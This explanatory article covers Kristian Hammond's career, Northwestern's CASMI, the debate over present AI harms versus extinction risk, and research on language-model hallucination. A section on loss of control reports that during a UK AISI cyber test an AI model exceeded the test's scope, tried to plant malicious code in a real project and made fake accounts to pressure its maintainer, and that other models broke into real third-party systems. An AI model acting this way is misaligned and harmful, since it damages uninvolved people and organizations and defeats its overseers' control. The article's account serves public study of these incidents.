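# Kristian Hammond, Northwestern's Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence, and the public debate on AI harms

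## Hammond's career and the founding of CASMI

Kristian Hammond is a professor of computer science at Northwestern University and directs its Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI), which funds research into how artificial intelligence (AI) harms people and how developers can prevent it. He has worked on AI since the 1980s, and in 2010 he co-founded Narrative Science, a company whose software turned data into written reports. In op-eds, broadcast interviews and dozens of short notes on the news, he has argued that AI safety should begin with the harms people suffer now, and that talk of human extinction distracts from them.

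### From philosophy to automated sportswriting

Hammond studied philosophy at Yale and planned to go to law school, according to Morris (2025), in *Riding the AI Wave*, a profile for Northwestern's magazine. He had taken one computer science course when Chris Riesbeck, a fellow member of a local science-fiction club, suggested he try working as a programmer. After nine months of programming, he chose computing over law. Hammond earned a doctorate in computer science at Yale in 1986, built an AI laboratory at the University of Chicago, and moved to Northwestern in 1998. The university's announcement, Northwestern Engineering's *Kristian Hammond Named Inaugural Osborn Professor* (2018), dates the move to 1999. He has directed Northwestern's master's program in AI since it began. Since 2016 he has also led CS + X, an effort to bring computational methods into fields such as law and medicine.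 A speaker biography from SIM, an association of technology executives, describes his outlook as humanizing computers to stop mechanizing people.

Narrative Science began as a student project. John Templon, a sportswriter with a physics background, and Nick Allen, a computer scientist turned journalist, wrote a program called StatsMonkey as graduate students at Northwestern. According to Levin's *Sportswriting Is Monkey Business*, the program took a game's box score and play-by-play record, picked a storyline that fit the numbers, and produced a recap under the byline "The Machine." Hammond supervised the work with his colleague Larry Birnbaum. In 2010 the two professors and Stuart Frankel, a former executive at the advertising firm DoubleClick, turned the idea into a company. Its main product, Quill, generated text for Forbes.com, children's baseball leagues, and large firms that wanted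 management reports based on their internal data.

For example, Quill wrote the recap of an April 28, 2015, game between two Little League teams in Sonoma County, California. *Algorithmic Authors*, in Communications of the ACM, reprints the recap. The Tow Center's *How Automated Journalism Works* describes the stages such software goes through.

The software starts from a table of the game's statistics, which somebody enters in a mobile app. It then computes facts from the entries. In this game the winning pitcher allowed two runs over two and a third innings, with four strikeouts, two walks and no hits, while the losing pitcher gave up four runs in two innings. Next, the software ranks the facts by importance, using criteria that people who know baseball wrote beforehand. A hitless outing is the sort of fact that ranks high under such criteria. Finally, it arranges the top facts by rule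 and puts them into words. The published recap opened with the winning pitcher, who "got it done on the bump" (the pitcher's mound), and then turned to the losing pitcher.

Every stage depended on knowledge that people had put in by hand. They had to specify, for instance, that the team with the most runs wins, regardless of hits. Hammond called Quill's approach "old-school AI". Its builders listed the things that exist in a baseball game (pitchers, hitters, balls, strikes, runs), the relations between them, and different wordings for each relation. He thought producing the sentences was easier than working out what mattered in the numbers, since a rout calls for a different story from a close game.

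Errors were still possible. James Kotecki of Automated Insights, a competitor, warned that a single changed word or added adjective could make a sentence false. The method also needed tidy data and a specialist to write the rules, so it suited little beyond sports and company earnings. Salesforce, the business software company, bought Narrative Science in 2021 and added its technology to Tableau, a tool for charting data.

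A year later, ChatGPT made generative AI famous. This very different technique produces text, images, audio or video. Its text comes from a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text that writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or word fragment. Quill started with a table of facts and put them into words. A language model has no such table unless someone supplies one, so its accuracy depends on how closely the likely wording follows the facts. Morris quotes Hammond as saying that chatbots "are looking for the most likely answer" and not the right one. But a language model can write about a much wider range of subjects, because nobody has to teach it the rules of each one first, as they would the rules of baseball for Quill.

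### A partnership with a product tester

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which was known for testing products and was 128 years old in 2022, funded CASMI. Its nonprofit research arm is now called UL Research Institutes. Northwestern and UL had been working together since 2020 to map how machine learning, the technique of training software on data, affects human health and safety. On February 15, 2022, they announced a permanent center for the work. UL's Digital Safety Research Institute would commit $7 million over three years, Northwestern would host the center, and the two would lead it jointly, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Northwestern Launches Research Hub for AI Safety, Equity* (2022). Hammond said the aim was to "go beyond platitudes" and work out what it means in practice for these systems to be safe.

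The center opened on April 8, 2022. Northwestern Engineering's *CASMI Celebrates Launch with Ribbon Cutting, Panel Discussion* records the speeches given that day. Terrence Brady, UL's chief executive, said that UL now needed to be involved in digital security and AI because decision-making software had become so deeply embedded in everyday life. Christopher Cramer, UL's chief research officer, had spoken in February of developing tests and holding machine learning to standards, which is close to what UL had always done with products. Northwestern's aims were more academic. Milan Mrksich, its vice president for research, valued corporate partners for their knowledge of which problems most need solving, and Samir Khuller, who held the chair of computer science, looked forward to students encountering the problems they would face after graduation.

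Cramer called the arrangement unusual for industry's work with universities, and pointed to an advisory board that included developers of commercial products. The first five outside researchers to receive funding, from New York University, MIT, the University of Wisconsin, the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Cal Poly, also joined the center's governance advisory committee. This is a practical way for a small network to get expert advice, but advisers who receive funding from the center are less independent of it.

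### What the center funds

Hammond said in Northwestern Engineering's *AI Is Fast. AI Is Smart. But Is It Safe?* (2024) that the center aims to find out what harm AI systems do, trace it to the part of the system that caused it, and write best practices for avoiding it. CASMI's *Projects* describes a two-phase framework for the research grants. Researchers first establish the facts about a system's data, its algorithm, and how people interact with it. They then judge the system against the goals and values of the field where it will be used, so a hospital and a police department may reach different conclusions about similar software.

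CASMI's largest documented round of grants dates from November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The center gave eight projects at seven institutions up to $275,000 each over two years, $2.2 million in all. Northwestern Engineering's *Funding New Research to Operationalize Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) announced the grants the following February. Stevie Chancellor of the University of Minnesota set out to learn when social media recommendations help people with mental illnesses and when they hurt them. David Choffnes and Christo Wilson of Northeastern University proposed to study "dark patterns," interface designs that interfere with people's decisions, in AI-equipped consumer devices. Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon studied the use of algorithmic predictions in social work, where the outcome that matters is often hard to measure. Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin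 studied the risks that developers inherit when they build on large pre-trained models such as GPT-3. Li's project is the only one of the eight that centers on language models, and none concerns the loss of human control over AI.

One of CASMI's first projects, on road safety, found gaps between urban and rural areas in crowd-sourced and geographic data, so a system built on such data will serve some places worse than others. In May 2023, CASMI researchers reported that a common machine learning technique meant to improve accuracy was more likely to worsen fairness for historically disadvantaged groups. Both findings appear in CASMI's *News*, the center's running list of its activities. The second is more useful to developers, who might well adopt the technique without expecting it to have a downside.

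In a third project, researchers recorded the eye movements of 11 people with disabilities and concluded that gaze signals could probably make assistive devices smoother to control. The sample was large enough to suggest a design but too small to show that it works for most users. In other early work, researchers examined algorithmic personality tests that employers use and found them unreliable.

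The center also held workshops, where measurement was a recurring topic. It hosted one on data-driven policing in July 2022 and another, "Toward a Safety Science of AI," in January 2023. In July 2023 it brought together 32 scholars from universities, industry and government. According to CASMI's *Measuring Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, Hammond told them that best practices would have to wait until there was a way to measure harm. In October 2023 CASMI held a workshop in Washington on the same question, to help expand the AI Risk Management Framework, guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency. CASMI has also supported the AI Incident Database, a public, open-source record of reported harms and near-harms involving AI systems.

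On February 14, 2024, Hammond and Daniel Linna, who teaches in the engineering and law schools, briefed members of the Illinois House committees on cybersecurity and civil law. On March 18 Hammond briefed the Chicagoland Chamber of Commerce. In Northwestern Engineering's *Engaging with Lawmakers, Business Leaders to Promote AI Safety* (2024), he explained that legislators need to understand the reality of what they are regulating, and that companies need to understand the harms before they deploy anything. There is no record of whether either briefing changed a bill or a purchase. That November CASMI was one of 22 Chicago Innovation Awards winners, chosen from 350 nominations.

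### The commentator

Far more people know of Hammond through the news than through CASMI's research. Northwestern's press office promotes him to journalists. When the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, the office offered him for interviews in Northwestern University's *AI expert available on White House's blueprint* (2022), and he published a response that month in The Hill, a Washington political newspaper. Interview requests multiplied after ChatGPT's release. By the end of 2024 he had spoken to The New York Times, The Washington Post, CNN, CBS News and ABC News, and was a regular on Chicago television and radio.

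In April 2024 he began his own series, "Notes on the News", of short reactions, each to a single story or trend. CASMI lists 54 of them between April and December of that year. Subjects include students making pornographic deepfakes (AI-made fake images) of their classmates, Google's AI search answers, the Kids Online Safety Act, Waymo's self-driving cars and the Nobel Prizes. A companion video series on YouTube covers AI's effects, with attention to safety and harm.

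The format makes Hammond's views hard to pin down, because they are spread across dozens of responses written within days of an event and seldom revisited. Many deal with subjects on which CASMI never funded research, such as copyright or Google's greenhouse gas emissions. Although the responses appear under the center's name, they are his opinions on news stories, not its findings.

### CASMI since 2024

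The last of the notes, on speech-to-text software in hospitals, appeared in December 2024. It is among the last entries on CASMI's news page, where the center had posted nothing newer as of July 2026. The two-year grants of November 2022 would have run out in late 2024, and UL's original three-year commitment in early 2025.

Even so, Northwestern continues to treat the center as active. In October 2025 Northwestern University's *Kris Hammond*, a page in its guide to experts, still listed him as CASMI's director. Northwestern Engineering's *Notes on the News* did the same in June 2026 and described the collaboration with UL in the present tense. In July 2026 Northwestern Engineering's *Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence* still presented CASMI as hosted by Northwestern and led jointly with UL, and it mentioned neither new funding nor an end to the earlier funding. As late as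 August 2026 CASMI was inviting proposals for PRIME, its program of short projects that bring researchers from different institutions together at Northwestern. Standing web pages are weak evidence, however, because they can go years without an update.

The best evidence that CASMI is still active is Hammond's remark in the fall of 2025, reported by Morris, that the center "is funding a dozen projects" on AI's effects on mental health, children, law, medicine and journalism. That number is hard to match to the center's published list. In June 2026 CASMI listed 16 separate projects, and Northwestern had already named a leader for each of them in February 2023, except for Brenna Argall's work at Northwestern on assistive robots. Either the dozen includes newer grants that the center has not listed, or Hammond was counting older projects that were still running.

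## Whether AI safety should start from present harms or extinction risk

Hammond's fullest account of how to make AI safe is *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper he wrote with two Northwestern colleagues, Einarsson and Azzo, after CASMI's January 2023 workshop. According to McCormick School of Engineering's *Defining Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he told participants that the workshop did not have to produce one view of safety and asked them to consider the full range of possible harms. The white paper reports what the three took to be the participants' consensus, so some of its opinions may not be Hammond's own.

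### Five steps and three kinds of harm

An aircraft is safe if it arrives, keeps its passengers unhurt and does not damage the environment. For AI, the paper lists several competing definitions. A safe system might be one that harms nobody, one that does more good than harm, one that does less harm than whatever it replaces, or one that might do less harm in the future. A self-driving car that hurts half as many people as human drivers do would meet the third definition but not the first. The paper does not pick a definition, and suggests that researchers list specific harms instead of asking whether a whole system is safe.

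They propose five steps: identify the kinds of harm, determine which types of system tend to cause them, measure how bad they are, remedy them in existing systems, and prevent them in new ones.

The authors would identify harms by consulting safety engineers from older fields and studying past incidents, above all through the AI Incident Database. According to CASMI, the database held more than 2,400 reports covering more than 400 incidents in March 2023. Such a database works best for harms that somebody notices, such as a car crash that makes the news. A job applicant rejected by hiring software may never learn that software was involved.

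The paper sorts harms by who suffers them. An automated system that fires a worker by mistake harms an individual. A hiring system that has learned to discriminate against women harms a group. Social media that keeps millions of young people scrolling for hours, and leaves many of them depressed, harms society.

Sorting harms by whether they affect individuals, groups or society is useful because the causes differ. Harms to individuals usually come from bugs or oversights, which may be easy to fix but hard to find in advance. Harms to groups usually come from biased data. People who know the subject can spot the bias before anyone builds the system, but repairing a finished system means correcting the data or collecting it again. Harms to society mostly come from systems that work as their makers intended, so there is no bug to fix, and each user's loss is small enough to overlook.

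### Putting numbers on harm

For the third step, the authors suggest combining the severity of a harm with the scale of the system that causes it. They draw a diagram with those two axes but give no formula. The simplest formula would multiply severity by the number of people affected.

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a serious injury counts for 1,000 points and a spell of distress about one's looks counts for 1. A fleet of self-driving cars that seriously injures 50 people a year scores 50,000. A social media feed that distresses 200,000 users a year scores 200,000, four times as much. If the fleet grows tenfold and its accident rate stays the same, it injures 500 people a year and scores 500,000. The paper makes the same point, that self-driving cars do more harm as the fleet grows unless their accident rate falls.

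People can measure present harms by counting injuries and surveying users, but scoring a harm that has never happened also requires its probability. With invented points again, eight billion deaths at 100,000 points each come to 800 trillion, which must then be multiplied by the chance of human extinction that year. A chance of one in four billion would give extinction the same score as the social media feed. No one can tell from a database of past incidents whether the chance is one in four billion, one in four hundred, or zero, so whoever guesses the probability decides the ranking. Leaving extinction out is also a guess, because it has the same effect as entering zero.

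Einarsson and colleagues concede much of this. They write that frameworks drawn from past harms would help developers avoid repeating mistakes but would not stop anyone from building a new kind of harmful system. They add that preventing every new harm to individuals "may prove impossible," and that harms to society may be hard to detect until they are large. CASMI did support some forward-looking work. One team developed DANGER, a framework that generates stress tests for safety-critical systems, and another used scenario writing to explore plausible risks.

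But the paper also calls prevention in new systems "unattainable" until developers have remedied the harm in existing ones. This goes further than the argument supports. Knowing how old systems failed helps, but a tester can look for a dangerous ability in a new model while hiring software elsewhere is still biased.

### Audits and regulation

In 2022, the White House released an AI blueprint, a set of voluntary recommendations. In a statement from Northwestern University, Hammond called it "a powerful first step" that set out what to do but left open the practical question of how to do it. He also wrote an article in The Hill titled "Artificial Intelligence: Is it safe?"

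The white paper's main proposed method is a safety audit modeled on the work of CASMI's partner UL. People prefer products with UL's mark, which gives manufacturers a reason to submit to its tests even though UL is not a regulator and cannot take an unsafe product off the market. Similarly, an AI developer could pass an audit to show that a system was free of known harms, and worry less about liability.

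The comparison has two problems. First, an audit against a list of known harms can miss harms that aren't on the list. Second, the person who buys a toaster is usually the one it might electrocute, but employers buy hiring software and applicants bear the harm, so consumer preference protects applicants much less. The authors admit that ways of persuading system owners to reduce harm are "largely nonexistent" and that their last two steps are largely speculative. Workshop participants also suggested legislation and legal liability.

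The paper argues that it is unrealistic to expect well-judged laws until experts have identified the harms those laws should target. By contrast, in 10News' June 2023 story *Experts US needs to take steps to regulate rapidly evolving AI*, Hammond wanted rules "today" for systems that are biased, cause depression or addiction, or talk people into things they don't want to do. The two positions are compatible only if experts already understand those harms, and Hammond said they do. He was also fairly positive when governments acted. That November, he described President Biden's executive order on AI as a matter of improving things and getting federal agencies to take charge of the problem areas they saw.

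### The charge of distraction

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The Columbia Journalism Review explained that the statement was only 22 words because the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it.

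Hammond responded almost at once on the Chicago radio show Steve Cochran on The Big 89. The summary of the interview, *Center for A.I. Safety says artificial intelligence poses 'risk of extinction'*, describes a conversation about AI's risks and its possible benefits under reasonable regulation. CASMI used its own headline for the interview to call for a focus on current risks. The following month, in the 10News story, Hammond called the idea that AI could wipe out humanity "shockingly overly dramatic" and a "distraction." He argued that researchers understood the harms of biased and addictive systems very well and that "no one's moving." He also accused technology executives of asking for regulation while declining to do what it would require. He said their companies would not reveal how they trained their systems or how they decided what users should not see.

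In October 2023, CBS News reported Hammond's views under a headline in which an "AI safety expert" called most scenarios of AI domination "quite stupid." CASMI summarized the piece more mildly, saying that AI is already causing problems that need attention now.

Many others made the same argument. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* warned that a focus on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, the public and researchers from mass surveillance, disinformation and manipulation. A *Nature* editorial made a similar case. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepted that future systems could pose extreme risks but put more urgent harms first, partly because researchers' resources are limited.

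Hammond rejects extinction as the starting point for AI safety, but he takes loss of control more seriously than the headlines suggest. He has advised the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research on the ethics of autonomous weapons, Morris reports. When AI company employees published an open letter about the technology's dangers in June 2024, Hammond wrote in *The Open Letter* that he had hoped the employees' letter would cover bias and inequality, misinformation, and "the risk of losing control over autonomous systems." He called all of these "the real dangers."

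Hammond complained that the letter dealt with non-disclosure agreements. He thought the signatories should break their silence and accept the consequences. He described them as former OpenAI employees, but Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024) reports 13 signatories, of whom 11 were current or former OpenAI staff and two were current or former Google DeepMind staff. His complaint also seems at odds with what he had told Scripps, because if companies will not disclose how their systems work, agreements that silence employees are part of the problem. He did grant that whistleblowers needed legal protection.

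### The case for attending to extinction

People who worry about extinction generally don't claim that it is likely. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped pioneer the technique behind today's AI, told Canadian parliamentarians in testimony recorded by openparliament.ca that researchers disagree about what will happen and nobody can predict it. Some scenarios are wonderful and others terrible, he said, so governments should fund research that makes the future easier to foresee and make sure to avoid the catastrophic cases, including machines that turn against people. Bengio treats disagreement among experts as a reason to act, whereas Hammond's approach is to wait until somebody has identified and measured the harm.

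*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the Nature editorial, relies on the principle in its title, that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower the probability at which it deserves attention. Few people would board a plane with a one percent chance of crashing. The weakness of this principle, as the invented sum above suggests, is that a large enough disaster can outrank everything else even if its probability is very small and can't be measured. Its defenders therefore need some reason to think the probability is not negligible. They often cite a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent put a 5 percent chance on outcomes as bad as human extinction from human-level AI. That figure is based on opinions, though they are the opinions of people who build such systems.

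Other researchers reject the choice between present harms and extinction risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does today can make other threats to humanity worse. On this view, some of the work CASMI funds would also reduce the risk of extinction, regardless of Hammond's own view of that risk.

### Does one worry crowd out the other?

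Calling talk of extinction a "distraction" from present harms is a causal claim, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes its premises one by one. One version holds that such talk feeds hype and investment in AI, which then draw attention away from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm. Even if the talk did feed the hype, that wouldn't mean people neglected present harms, and the paper notes that companies worry openly about immediate harms that could hurt their brands.

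Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report the best direct test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 from the United Kingdom and the rest from the United States. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely the outcomes were, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines.

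| What participants rated | Study | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | 1 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
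| | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A p-value is the chance of a result at least this large if the headlines made no difference. The adjustment accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Only the drop of 0.42 in Study 2 points toward distraction. Its p-value is just above 0.05, and the drop did not recur in Study 3, where the change was slightly positive. In Study 1, the existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of immediate harm. Participants in every group of Study 3 rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

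*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cited the result as confirmation and noted that Hoes had referred to existential risk as "sci-fi doom," so any bias she had probably worked against this finding. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate should not be "either-or."

However, Hammond mostly complained that companies and lawmakers were not acting, and showing people five headlines on a screen cannot test that. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), similarly says that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Those can be scarce in a way that worry is not. Money that CASMI grants to a study of dark patterns cannot also fund a study of runaway AI, and the reverse holds for other funders.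 Hammond's claim could therefore still be true of institutions, but he has offered no measurement to show it.

Even campaigners who fear extinction may have a reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not kept the public mobilized. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found more concern when the messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health.

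### How remote is loss of control?

When Hammond gave his 2023 interviews, the idea of an AI system escaping its operators' limits rested largely on argument. By late 2026 there was a documented incident. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having the model retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its practice at the time, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

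In the worst case, which AISI (2026) described in October, the model tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. It submitted the code and then created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but no real-world harm followed.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the test in simulated copies to examine whether the model could be excused for taking everything for a simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

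Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models broke into real third-party systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. Most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so four in 481 million is not the rate at which a connected model would misbehave.

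None of this evidence measures the chance of extinction. A model that makes fake accounts to win a test has not shown that it could resist a shutdown, let alone kill anyone. But the evidence weakens the case for leaving loss of control for later. Hammond lists loss of control as a real danger, and it has now produced near-harms of the kind that the AI Incident Database is meant to record. His method can therefore cover it, three years after he called for less attention to the long term.

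Some of Hammond's colleagues remain unconvinced. In ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago AI experts say concerns about humanity's demise are overblown* (2026), Daniel Linna, who had briefed Illinois legislators with Hammond in 2024, said most experts think AI is many breakthroughs away from a real threat to humanity. He also doubted the need for broad new regulation. Hank Hoffmann, who chairs computer science at the University of Chicago, called the "cinematic version" of the danger overblown, but he saw some value in a slowdown because AI now produces software faster than people can check it. Hoffmann's worry is more relevant here because AISI's incident involved an existing model and needed no further breakthrough.

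Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, offer a middle position. They expect AI to transform society, and they want evidence on whether AI could come to improve itself. But they think how fast people and organizations change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than the models' abilities will, and they reject the view that a superintelligence would overcome this limit. They favor a broad set of defenses centered on resilience, society's capacity to absorb shocks, with control of the models themselves as only one part. This approach has much in common with Hammond's interest in how people and institutions use AI, and it does not require settling the odds of extinction first. It depends heavily on change being slow enough for institutions to adapt.

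### Whether audits have arrived

The audit has held up best of the white paper's proposals. AISI's test closely resembles it, and that test exposed behavior that no list of past harms would have predicted. Outside scrutiny also helped in Anthropic's case. The company's first search found only three of its four break-ins, and it came across the transcripts containing the fourth while gathering material to share with METR, an independent evaluator.

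In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first state law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies behind the most advanced models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. Most makers of hiring software and navigation apps, which supplied several of the white paper's examples, are not large frontier developers.

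## Why language models make errors, and Hammond's remedy

In *The Hallucination Problem*, an August 2024 CASMI note, Hammond argued that a language model writes by choosing likely words, so it gets facts right only when the likely words are also true. Where its training text left a gap, the model fills it with the most likely wording. The result is often a hallucination, a false or invented statement that the model presents as fact.

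### The likely answer and the true one

Hammond collects screenshots of chatbots' mistakes. He told Morris that early chatbots might give George Clooney's age as 36, because he was most famous at that age. A chatbot might also name Richard M. Daley as mayor of Chicago, because Daley held the office for more than two decades and so appears in a lot of text about it.

Clooney was born on May 6, 1961, so he was 64 in October 2025. Suppose someone asked a chatbot his age that month. The table gives invented probabilities for the next word, depending on what the model's input contains besides the question.

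| Next word | Question alone | With his birth date and today's date | With his age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 40% | 1% | 1% |
| 63 | 4% | 15% | 1% |
| 64 | 6% | 80% | 97% |
| Anything else | 50% | 4% | 1% |

All three columns use the same model. Given only the question, a system that always picks the most likely word outputs 36, while one that draws words at random in proportion to their probabilities gets the age right six times in a hundred. Adding the two dates shifts most of the probability to 64, though the model can still get the subtraction wrong. Stating the age removes most of that risk.

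In another of Hammond's examples, the system could look things up and still made an error. Before a trip to New Orleans, he typed "solar eclipse March 2025" into an AI-powered search engine, which returned the answer that the moon would cover 82 percent of the sun in the afternoon. That was the previous year's eclipse, which had received more coverage. He realized this only because nobody on the news had mentioned an eclipse.

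Once a week he also asks ChatGPT for a biography of his father, the archaeologist Philip C. Hammond. Some versions describe a man like Indiana Jones, and others describe a technology entrepreneur. Clooney's outdated age was common in the training text, but that text probably contained little about Philip Hammond, so the model invents more.

### Better facts instead of more training

In an August 2024 note, Hammond calls hallucination a feature, not a bug, because the same process produces both true and false sentences. Anima Anandkumar of Caltech uses the same phrase in *Shining a light on AI hallucinations*, published in Communications of the ACM. Hammond compares a language model to a skilled copywriter whose press releases read well but are full of factual errors. He argues that an employer would give that copywriter better facts rather than more training.

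One way to do this is retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and gives the model both the passages and the question, as in the middle column of the table. Hammond thought this method had its own problems. One is that the answer has to exist somewhere as text, according to *SATYRN* (Sterbentz, Barrie and colleagues, 2024), a paper he co-wrote with CASMI funding. There may be no document that gives the average size of California's wildfires, even if a database lists every fire.

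Their system, Satyrn, calculates such facts first. Someone labels the database with a "ring," which lists the things the data describe (such as states and wildfires), their properties, and how they are connected. A "blueprint" for each type of report then specifies the calculations. A ranking report needs the subject's value and rank, the top three, and the average, among other figures. Ordinary software runs the calculations and puts the results into fixed sentences, such as one stating that Los Angeles ranks 15th for rent. A language model then receives these sentences and writes the report.

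Most of this resembles Quill, Narrative Science's product, but Quill also used rules to write the prose, while Satyrn uses a language model for that. Satyrn's blueprints work with any labeled database, so nobody has to write new rules for each subject.

The researchers generated 200 reports on subjects such as healthcare and criminal justice, and sorted more than 3,200 claims by hand.

| What the model received | Model | Supported by the data | Contradicted by the data | Not inferable from the data |
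|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | GPT-4 | 48% | 11% | 42% |
| Data files and a tool for writing code | GPT-4 | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Satyrn's results as tables | GPT-4 | 83% | 3% | 14% |
| Satyrn's results as tables | Mistral-7B | 55% | 31% | 14% |
| Satyrn's results as sentences | GPT-4 | 86% | 1% | 13% |
| Satyrn's results as sentences | Mistral-7B | 89% | 4% | 7% |

The results for Mistral-7B, a model small enough to run on one graphics card, are the best evidence for Hammond's view. It did slightly better than the much larger GPT-4 once the facts were given as sentences. The last column overstates the errors because it includes opinions and even correct definitions that Satyrn had not supplied.

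The comparison favors Satyrn, however. One version of GPT-4 received instructions but no data, and the version with the coding tool could handle only five of the eight subjects. The authors graded the reports themselves, using Satyrn's output as the answer key, although they checked disagreements against the data.

Hammond described models that work this way as "hallucinating the truth," but the facts they state are only as accurate as the database. In the paper's rent example, Satyrn reports that Glenwood Springs, Colorado, has the highest rent in the country at $28,465 a month, followed by Key West at $4,790. The first figure is probably an error in the data, yet a report that repeated it would count as accurate under the paper's grading. Sterbentz and colleagues acknowledge that users must check their own data.

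### OpenAI's account

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) agree with Hammond about pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper written mostly at OpenAI, they prove that this stage would lead to errors even if every sentence in the training text were true.

The proof treats writing as a kind of sorting. If a model gives valid statements higher probabilities than false ones, its probabilities can be used to sort one from the other. Where the sorting fails, the writing fails too:

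error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

Here δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text. Pretraining tends to keep this mismatch small. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know," so the middle term is about 0.005. If a model wrongly sorts 10 percent of statements about birthdays and δ is close to zero, at least 19 percent of its answers will be false.

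Birthdays are hard for language models because no pattern connects a person to a date. For facts like these, the paper shows that the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If that share is 20 percent, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Models rarely miss Einstein's birthday, which appears many times. Hammond's father's birthday probably appears rarely, if at all, so a model is more likely to get it wrong.

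The two accounts differ on what happens next. Developers train the model further to make it useful and judge the result with standard tests called benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." A model with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore scores higher on average by guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for expressing uncertainty.

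Their remedy is to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, a guess breaks even at 75 percent confidence, because 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. Below that confidence, "I don't know" scores better on average.

Hammond's note cites a study that found hallucinations inevitable however advanced models become. Kalai and colleagues reply that this is true only of models that have had no training beyond pretraining. A program with a list of stored answers and a calculator, which otherwise outputs "I don't know," would never hallucinate. Such a program is hardly a language model, but it shows that Hammond's analogy overlooks the training a copywriter needs to learn to ask for missing facts. Kalai and colleagues also don't think search is enough, because a model still gains by guessing when the search finds nothing.

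*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) defends a position close to Hammond's. It argues that a language model cannot detect when it lacks grounds for a statement, so "I don't know" is just another phrase it has learned to produce in certain contexts. But users mainly need the model to say it at the right times, and researchers can measure whether it does.

### Does training reduce hallucination?

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers rewarded models for saying "I don't know" during training. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models.

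In a second test, which left the training and the facts unchanged, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put 4,326 factual questions to four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. In one version, each model answered twice, compared its answers, and declined to answer if they disagreed. This reduced the number of wrong answers but also lowered accuracy, so a developer aiming for high accuracy would not adopt it. When the question stated how errors would be penalized, the same method scored better than answering without the comparison at every penalty.

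The experiment also gives Hammond some support. With penalties of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero when they answered plainly. A program that always output "I don't know" would have done better, so telling a model the rules did not eliminate its overconfidence.

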